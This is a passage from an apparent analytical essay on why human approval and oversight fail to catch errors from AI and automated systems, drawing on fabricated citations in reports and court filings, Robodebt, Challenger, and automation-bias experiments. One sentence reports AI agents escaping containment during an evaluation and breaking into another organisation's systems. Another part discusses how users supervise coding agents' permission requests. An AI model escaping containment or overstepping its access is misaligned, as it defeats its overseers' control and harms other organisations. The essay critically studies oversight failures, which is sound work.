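Deloitte refunded A$97,587.11 including tax, about 22% of the original contract price. The amount appears in a letter, among papers that DEWR (2025) released, in which the department asked for its final instalment back. A department spokesperson later confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000 (about US$63,000) on a contract originally worth about A$440,000. News reports left the size of the refund unclear. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), in the *Australian Financial Review*, said the department would not reveal the amount. Paoli (2025) wrote in *Fortune* of a partial refund for a $290,000 report, and readers could easily mistake that figure, the full price in US dollars, for the refund.

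That letter also shows that the origin of the citations had been lost. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR answered that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never told it that AI was the cause.

### Embarrassment and harm

Fabricated references have also turned up in South Africa's draft policy on AI, in its white paper on immigration, and in threat reports from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In one of the ENISA reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. At that rate, an editor who checked ten footnotes at random would have a 58% chance of finding no errors, and would need to check more than fifty for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To be sure of finding all 26, the editor would have to check every footnote.

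On present evidence, all of these cases caused only embarrassment. The draft policy and the white paper set out proposals, so a false footnote in either could not hurt anyone until officials acted on the passage it supported. A company might use ENISA's reports more directly, to decide which attacks to prepare for, but a wrong footnote under a correct description of an attack would not lead it to defend the wrong thing. A police intelligence report containing an AI error had a much more direct bearing on people's lives, because the report was part of the case for banning visiting football supporters.

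The Deloitte report is the closest of the four to operational harm, because DEWR says it has begun to act on the review's urgent findings and the system under review can affect whether people receive their benefits. Harm would follow if a recommendation based on an invented source had led the department to treat jobseekers wrongly, but the released papers contain no sign of that. The department told the *Australian Financial Review* that the recommendations had not changed, while a critic told the newspaper that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed method. The unchanged recommendations are weak evidence either way, because one would expect them to stay the same if the false references had not affected them, and also if nobody had seriously reconsidered the passages those references supported.

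Invented references probably appear so often in the known cases because outsiders can prove they are fake. A sceptical reader needs only a library catalogue or an email to the supposed author, but somebody still has to check. In court, an opposing lawyer has a professional reason to look up a fabricated case, but nobody has the job of opposing a consultancy report. Other errors are much harder to expose from outside. If a report recommends Option A but omits the analyst's condition about the supplier, every footnote may still be correct, and a reader would need the analyst's original draft to discover the omission.

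## How people approve work they have not checked

The head of engineering who signed the maintenance schedule could check from his desk whether every machine was listed, whether the dates clashed with a planned shutdown, and whether any interval looked absurd. But his signature also covered the 4,000-hour interval for a hot-water pump, and he couldn't tell whether that was right because the answer was in a manual that nobody had attached.

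Approval fails for several common reasons, which often combine. An approver with too many items can't open the sources for most of them, and she may not have access to some. So she checks what she can see, such as layout, spelling and arithmetic, much as the official in the Deloitte case tested the links in the footnotes. She may assume that the person before her checked the content, while he relies on her to catch whatever he missed. Refusing also tends to be harder than signing. Anyone who refuses has to give a reason and delay colleagues immediately, whereas the consequences of a bad approval come later, if at all, and the other signatories share them.

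### Minutes per item

Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day for approvals. Reading an item takes 3 minutes, and comparing it with its sources takes another 12. She has to sign every item, so she reads them all and spends the remaining time comparing items with their sources. In the table, one item in twenty contains an error that she can find only by opening the source.

| Items a day | Minutes spent reading | Items checked against sources | Share checked | Errors missed a day, on average |
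|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 15 | 38% | 1.25 |
| 60 | 180 | 10 | 17% | 2.5 |
| 80 | 240 | 5 | 6% | 3.75 |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | 0% | 5 |

A reviewer's checking drops off much faster than her workload grows. At 100 items a day, she is busy all day and signs everything without opening any sources, yet her signature looks the same as it did at 20. Asking her to be more careful would achieve little. If each item came with the relevant source passage attached, comparing them would take 2 minutes instead of 12, and she could check every item on a 60-item day.

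*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on people using AI advice, found that source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Most of the studies recorded only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they checked it, so the role of checking is partly a guess.

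The reviewing workload is growing in software teams, where AI now writes a lot of code and a colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged. Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that developers on teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and that review times were 91% longer. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if AI speeds up writing code but not reviewing it. Distrust alone evidently does not make developers check AI-written code. In a survey that the code-checking company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers did not fully trust such code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

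Coding agents also run commands, and many ask the user's permission first by default. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Careful reviewers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so the rate does not show whether users checked them. To measure how well people review requests, someone would have to plant harmful ones and count how many people approved them.

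Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a better use of their attention, provided they notice a harmful action before it finishes.

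### Lawyers and invented cases

Perhaps people would find the time to check if they had more to lose. Court filings are close to a natural test of this, because an American lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it personally, and a judge can fine her, strike out the brief or refer her for professional discipline. Lawyers have also had ample warning since June 2023, when a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in the widely reported case *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

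The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 matters worldwide on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. A week earlier, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

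Of those 587 entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money. More than half recorded neither. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38, although some sums include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

Personal liability has not stopped the problem. It may have reduced it, but this is hard to tell because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. For example, if that number rose fivefold while the cases doubled, the rate per filing fell by 60%. Detection has also changed, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. The database shows some sign of this. In late December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it held 939 decisions from before 2026, so most of the extra 227 were probably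 older decisions found in the meantime.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves avoids some of these difficulties, because self-represented litigants have no licence to lose. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 208 American cases involving lawyers in 2025 and 256 in 2026 up to 27 July, compared with 308 and 405 involving self-represented litigants. Scaled up to a full year, the 2026 figures are 2.2 times the previous year's for lawyers and 2.3 times for self-represented litigants. If fear of losing a licence were a growing restraint, lawyers' cases should have risen noticeably more slowly. This is weak evidence, because courts can also penalise self-represented people, the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds, and liability could still be keeping lawyers at a much lower rate per filing.

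Checking a legal brief has also become more work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default ChatGPT models. The share of fabricated citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and often more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. Lawyers caught filing fabricated citations have told courts that they lacked the time to check. Self-represented litigants often lack access to commercial legal databases as well.

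Many of the lawyers caught submitting AI errors to courts have no colleague to check their work. Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices make up most of the American legal profession, so this does not prove that they are more careless than large ones.

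Looking up a case takes a minute and shows whether it exists, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 matters involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. Some lawyers have confused these two checks even after their errors were found. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes one who learned that his quotations were not in the cited decisions and filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them, which the judge called a cover-up.

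An AI error in a court order takes legal effect when a judge signs the order. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge in that case as having used AI. Two weeks earlier, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist. By then, the parties in both cases had already been through a ruling they should never have received.

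### Robodebt

The lawyers could have looked up what they signed, but the document that went to Cabinet for approval of Australia's Robodebt scheme left out the most important fact.

Robodebt was a government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office, divided evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Unless she could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, she would receive a demand for repayment.

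A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later traced how this was approved. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, starts in late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A former director there remembered the advice as firmer, and SBS reported that she called it "black and white". In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, told ministers that the law would have to change. The Minister for Social Services agreed that the two departments should work on the change.

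By 3 March, less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, in a budget round with 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. Ministers who had only the proposal could not have found the flaw by reading it more carefully. In Hill's terms, the formation–authorisation gap was wide, and it was partly deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled officers of the other department while they were preparing the submission.

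A later review gave the scheme more authority. After newspapers reported that people were being chased for money they did not owe, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in 2017. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging without citing any law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that the scheme had changed since then. The anti-corruption commission later found that one of these officials had intentionally misled him, and found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. The Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then cited his report against anyone who questioned whether Robodebt was legal.

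The government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which presumably includes people who never paid. Families received demands at Christmas, and the press reported a young man's suicide.

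Robodebt automated decisions with a fixed rule and division, not machine learning, so it is not evidence of how often AI systems err, but its approval process is relevant to them. Officials removed an awkward condition from a document, and their superiors approved what was left. That one approval then governed hundreds of thousands of decisions. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for details. From September 2016, the system sent out 20,000 letters a week and left the recipients to find the errors. An organisation that replaces such officers with an AI system removes the same check.

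AI makes the approver's job harder in one respect. Anyone could have found the flaw in averaging by working through the example of the woman who lost her job, whereas a fault in a language model may show up only after extensive testing. However, the scheme lasted as long as it did because officials deceived its reviewers, and most AI errors involve no such deceit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should accompany the proposal. That would have given the 2014 warning to the ministers who approved the scheme.

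### The Challenger seals

Engineers had documented the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and managers had approved flying with it. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints between sections of the booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but from 1981 onwards engineers sometimes found erosion on those recovered after a flight. They studied the damage, judged that it was within a safe margin, and expected a second ring to hold if the first one failed. The next flight came back safely, and reviewers came to expect the erosion, which had at first been a surprise.

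The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly, whereas in the popular account managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Each approval became part of the evidence for the next, so nobody chose to accept a dangerous seal at any single meeting.

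On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and cold might stop the seals from closing. NASA's managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the burden of proof as having reversed by then, so that engineers who once had to show that a flight was safe now had to show that it was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

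Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a one-in-25 chance of such a disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance that the first 24 would avoid one. Those 24 flights were therefore poor evidence of safety, and most of them launched on warmer days. An approver who has signed 24 AI-drafted reports without hearing of a problem is in a similar position. NASA did recover its boosters and examine the seals, but if nobody goes back to check the reports, the approver doesn't know whether they contained errors.

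Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are drifting in the same way. They identify four causes in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an internal structure that keeps warnings from reaching decision-makers, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They find all four in AI development, where the companies largely write and apply their own safety policies.

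The comparison is plausible, and the point about self-certification is probably its strongest part. But the paper offers little evidence that the drift is happening. It cites four works for the claim that the burden of proof has already reversed at AI companies, and three of them date from 2014 to 2018, before most of the products in question existed. Its most concrete incident is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another organisation's systems. That was certainly a warning sign, but whether it was normalised depends on how the company treated it afterwards, which the paper does not examine. Perrow's objection to learning only from accidents also applies, since all three of the paper's historical cases ended in disaster.

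The word "deviance" is also hard to apply to AI companies, because they have few settled standards and it is often unclear what they would be deviating from. NASA, by contrast, had a design standard that the eroded seals violated. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge much of this, including that the evidence fits companies that are learning as well as companies that are drifting. They suggest comparing the dates of each company's safety policy revisions with outside events. Revisions would suggest learning if they follow new safety findings, and normalisation if they follow a competitor's launch. Until someone does this, their paper is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding.

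### Whether a human reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they let an agency defend a faulty system by pointing to the human in charge, and they shift blame from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

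Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family to compare the score with. This result is largely compatible with Green's argument, since he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they rely on a reviewer.

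Removing the compliance officers made Robodebt far more harmful, which counts against the view that human review is mostly for show. The Ombudsman was roughly the kind of outside institution that Green would trust more than a front-line clerk, but his approval shielded the scheme from criticism for two more years. Moving oversight to an institution helps only if it can get the documents and officials answer its questions truthfully.

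In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator may have had little control over what happened. Her cases include Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed operators who had been working from misleading instruments. A reviewer who signs 100 AI-drafted items a day, with no time to open a source, is in a similar position, because her signature makes her responsible for errors that her employer gave her no realistic chance of finding.

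Blaming the person who signed can be fair. A lawyer who files an invented case could have looked it up, or cited fewer cases if she lacked the time to check them. Organisations can also be held responsible. Blanchard and colleagues recount that when an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Whether it is fair to blame a person depends on whether they had the time, the sources and the authority to stop the error. The head of engineering had the authority and could have sent for the manual, but he had six hundred lines to sign and no reason to pick out that one.

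## How people come to rely on a system that is sometimes wrong

Once the head of engineering had signed the schedule, the fitters had even less reason to question it than he did. They had a figure to work from, the pump was running and other jobs were waiting, so they left the seal alone.

Trust is an attitude, and it does not always lead to reliance. An accountant may trust a tool completely but check its figures because her employer insists. People can also rely on a system they do not trust. Misplaced reliance leads to two kinds of mistake, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual definitions. An error of commission is following bad advice, as the fitters did. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if the factory had also installed an AI monitor to listen for leaks, a fitter might have stopped looking at the pump because the monitor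 was silent, and so missed a leak.

Omissions are harder to trace than bad advice, because there is no statement to point to. They were the main worry in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, for which Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the units that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. Conventional tools had given these units too many false alarms. As the units handed more decisions to language models, the interviewees worried more about real attacks that a model had dismissed and nobody had looked at.

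In their review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it. A person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Only two of the studies examined doubt, and six examined checking. Few studies have examined the AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, so most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice.

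### Why people stop checking

When a system is often right, its users come to trust it, which makes its next mistake more persuasive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. Some of them then discussed five of the questions with a language model, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. The last of the five was always the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model argued for the wrong answer.

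Some students learned after each conversation whether the model had been right. It talked 67% of them out of their correct answer to the last question if it had been right all four times before, and still persuaded 21% if it had been wrong all four times. Among students who got no such feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had always been right and 48% if it had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

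In an earlier experiment without feedback, 128 students discussed a last question they were unsure about, and the figures were 90% and 89%. These students rated the consistently wrong model as wrong more often, but they followed it just as readily. Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build as the model proved reliable.

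People probably follow wrong advice less often in their own line of work than these students did, because the model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and the students got only about half of the questions right on their own. The finding about feedback is more likely to apply at work, because office workers seldom learn whether a summary was right.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how far people rely on a system and how far they have good reason to. Each satisfactory use raises reliance, while the justified level stays lower and varies with the task. Severe failures may be too rare to close the gap, so people may first notice it in a case with serious consequences. The paper is a perspective article without data, and its graph of the gap is only an illustration.

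When people check a system less, they find fewer of its mistakes, so it can seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a clerk handles 20 AI outputs a day, one in 20 is wrong, and she checks them all. She finds about one mistake a day. Then the system improves until one in 100 is wrong, and she cuts her checking to one output in five. She now finds about one mistake in every 500 outputs, or one every five weeks. In that time the system makes about five mistakes, and she misses four. If she judges the system by how often she finds a mistake, without allowing for how little she now checks, it will seem to err a fifth as often as it really does, and she will have missed most of the evidence that could have persuaded her to check more.

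People can be confident in an AI system's work even when they know their checks are incomplete. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed the tests supplied, and in others it passed those tests but contained a hidden defect. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 attempts. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

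Programmers caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This could mean that they quickly became complacent again, but the 11 attempts came from only six people. Across all tasks, programmers also caught hidden defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The result therefore needs repeating with a larger group.

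Effort also affects whether people catch and correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

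A few of the security staff admitted to Thurner and colleagues that they did not always verify a model's output. Interviewees' explanations for such lapses included time pressure, exhaustion, lack of expertise and growing familiarity with the tool. One manager predicted that people would find that a model worked well in daily life, skip a review at work "because it's easier", and then keep skipping reviews. More staff probably skip checks than admitted it, since few security professionals would want to tell a stranger that they do.

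The experimental evidence on time pressure is less clear than these explanations suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when it was wrong. In another 29 assessments, the AI led the experts to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

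### What wrong advice does to doctors and other users

Automation bias was a problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models. In a 2010 review, which Okumura summarises, Parasuraman and Manzey drew together studies from aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their limited attention.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the best-known medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

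Researchers have since run similar trials with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

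In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave members of the public reasoning problems and an optional chatbot whose accuracy they secretly controlled. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Time pressure and financial rewards changed how well people did overall, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy in every condition.

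In the other, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. The table gives the results of all these studies. The scores measure different things, so the table is best read across each row.

| Participants and task | With right advice | Without advice | With wrong advice |
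|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists rating mammograms | 79.7% | Not tested | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists rating mammograms | 82.3% | Not tested | 45.5% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | Not tested | 73.3% (half of the advice was wrong) |
| General public, reasoning problems | 71% | 46% | 31% |
| General public, film questions (third experiment, no money at stake) | Not tested | 28% | 10% |

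After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two groups of doctors in Pakistan was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. Their training evidently did not fully protect them, but every doctor in the trial had received it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

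The drop in the first three rows overstates the damage compared with having no AI, because it includes the loss of the help that right advice would have given. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a no-AI baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while right advice raised their chances of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability can only rise that much if it starts very low).

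All of these researchers also chose the error rate of the advice, and they set it far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people respond to wrong advice, but not of how often they receive it in practice.

Marcoccia and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know". In their first two experiments, the share who did so fell from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3% when participants could ask the AI. In the third experiment, which also measured confidence, the average rating rose from 30 to 76 with access to the AI when no money was at stake, even though accuracy fell by almost two-thirds. A clerk who doesn't know an answer usually checks with a colleague, but she won't do so if the AI leaves her feeling that she does know.

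Accuracy with the AI rose slightly, from 10% to 17%, when participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. People with the same incentive and no AI scored 33%. The threat of sanctions has likewise not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings. Changing what users see may help more. In a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing an accuracy rating beside each recommendation and a note on the model's general accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

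### When following the system is the better choice

Shaw and Nave's participants got 71% right with good advice from a chatbot, 31% with bad advice and 46% alone. On those figures, access to the chatbot would improve average accuracy if the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time, and almost any product that people pay for is more accurate than that. Relying on a system can therefore be sensible even if people follow nearly all of its mistakes. If a person is right 80% of the time and a system is right 95% of the time, the person does best by always following the system, unless they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

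This reasoning assumes all errors are equally serious, but they seldom are. It also depends on the system's accuracy on the specific task. The factory's AI system might have summarised 95% of the manual correctly, but the planner needed to know how well it handled intervals with exceptions.

People also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved diagnosis in a trial with 50 American doctors. Doctors with access had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access got almost no benefit from the model, either because they overruled it or because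 they did not ask it the right questions.

More recent results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews published in 2026, which find that doctors with language models outperform those without them on average for several kinds of diagnosis. However, the effect varies, and publication bias is a substantial risk.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, recall an older finding, algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a superior automated adviser after seeing it make small mistakes. This is compatible with calibration debt, its apparent opposite, if people respond mainly to the errors they can see. They may lose warranted trust in a chatbot that misspells a customer's name but continue to overtrust one that leaves the hot-water interval out of a summary, because the omission is harder to notice.

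There is also some evidence from real clinics that doctors don't simply copy what an AI gives them. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assistance with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, this doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment, because sensible doctors who agreed with a good chatbot would also have written ordinary notes.

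### When nobody is left who could catch the error

An organisation that has relied on a system too heavily may not be able to simply start checking again, as a person could, because the people who knew how to do the work have left or are out of practice, and the older method no longer exists.

Knowledge of the work is one of the few protections that recur across the experiments. Very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions much less often than inexperienced ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginner programmers caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience of using AI agents made no difference. Some of the security staff said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, even though colleagues considered the models most helpful to juniors.

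In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. People are expected to step in when automation fails, but it takes over the routine work that kept them skilled enough to do so. The clearest medical evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. After four centres began using AI to find growths that can turn into cancer, doctors' detection rate in examinations without the AI fell from 28% to 22%. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

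Skill loss is not inevitable. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study in which about 100 law students worked through a sequence of legal tasks. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early on did better later, when they no longer had it. The AI may have helped them understand the material. A short study of learners can't show what happens to professionals who stop practising for years, but this one suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how much they use it.

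Two official investigations show how much an organisation's decisions can add to individual automation bias. The first concerns the Patriot, an American air defence system that identifies incoming missiles and can fire at them largely automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar.

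The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The classification rules covered missiles used worldwide, but narrower rules based on Iraq's weapons would have excluded the Tornado. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was working without its full communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

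Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, it had faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A crew looking at an alarm needed to know how often alarms were right, and Patriots had shot at two friendly aircraft as well as the nine missiles. Crews could not judge this from the very low rate of two shootings in 41,000 friendly flights. The task force recommended giving operators more control, along with new training and displays.

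The Patriot crews were present when their system made its mistake, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency removed most of the people who might have noticed one. In October 2013 it replaced an ageing computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked benefit claims for discrepancies and could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any employee's involvement. According to press accounts, the agency shed about a third of its staff at around the same time.

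A federal appeals court described the method in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the claimants' allegations. MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread them over a year, and flagged people for suspected fraud if they had reported no income for some of those weeks. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically record them as having committed fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

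The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. In 2017 it reported that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups probably contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between them does not measure how much the staff helped. But roughly 10,000 people received a false finding of fraud after an employee had worked on their case.

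## How an organisation comes to believe a system and defend it

When the supervisor in the pump factory put the damp patch down to condensation, he was explaining away evidence against the schedule instead of questioning the schedule. This response to contrary evidence distinguishes institutional belief from reliance.

In this section, an organisation's "belief" in a system means a pattern in what its people do: which reports they investigate, what they tell outsiders, and who they expect to prove that a fault exists. Some of them may privately doubt the system throughout.

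### Why contrary evidence stops counting

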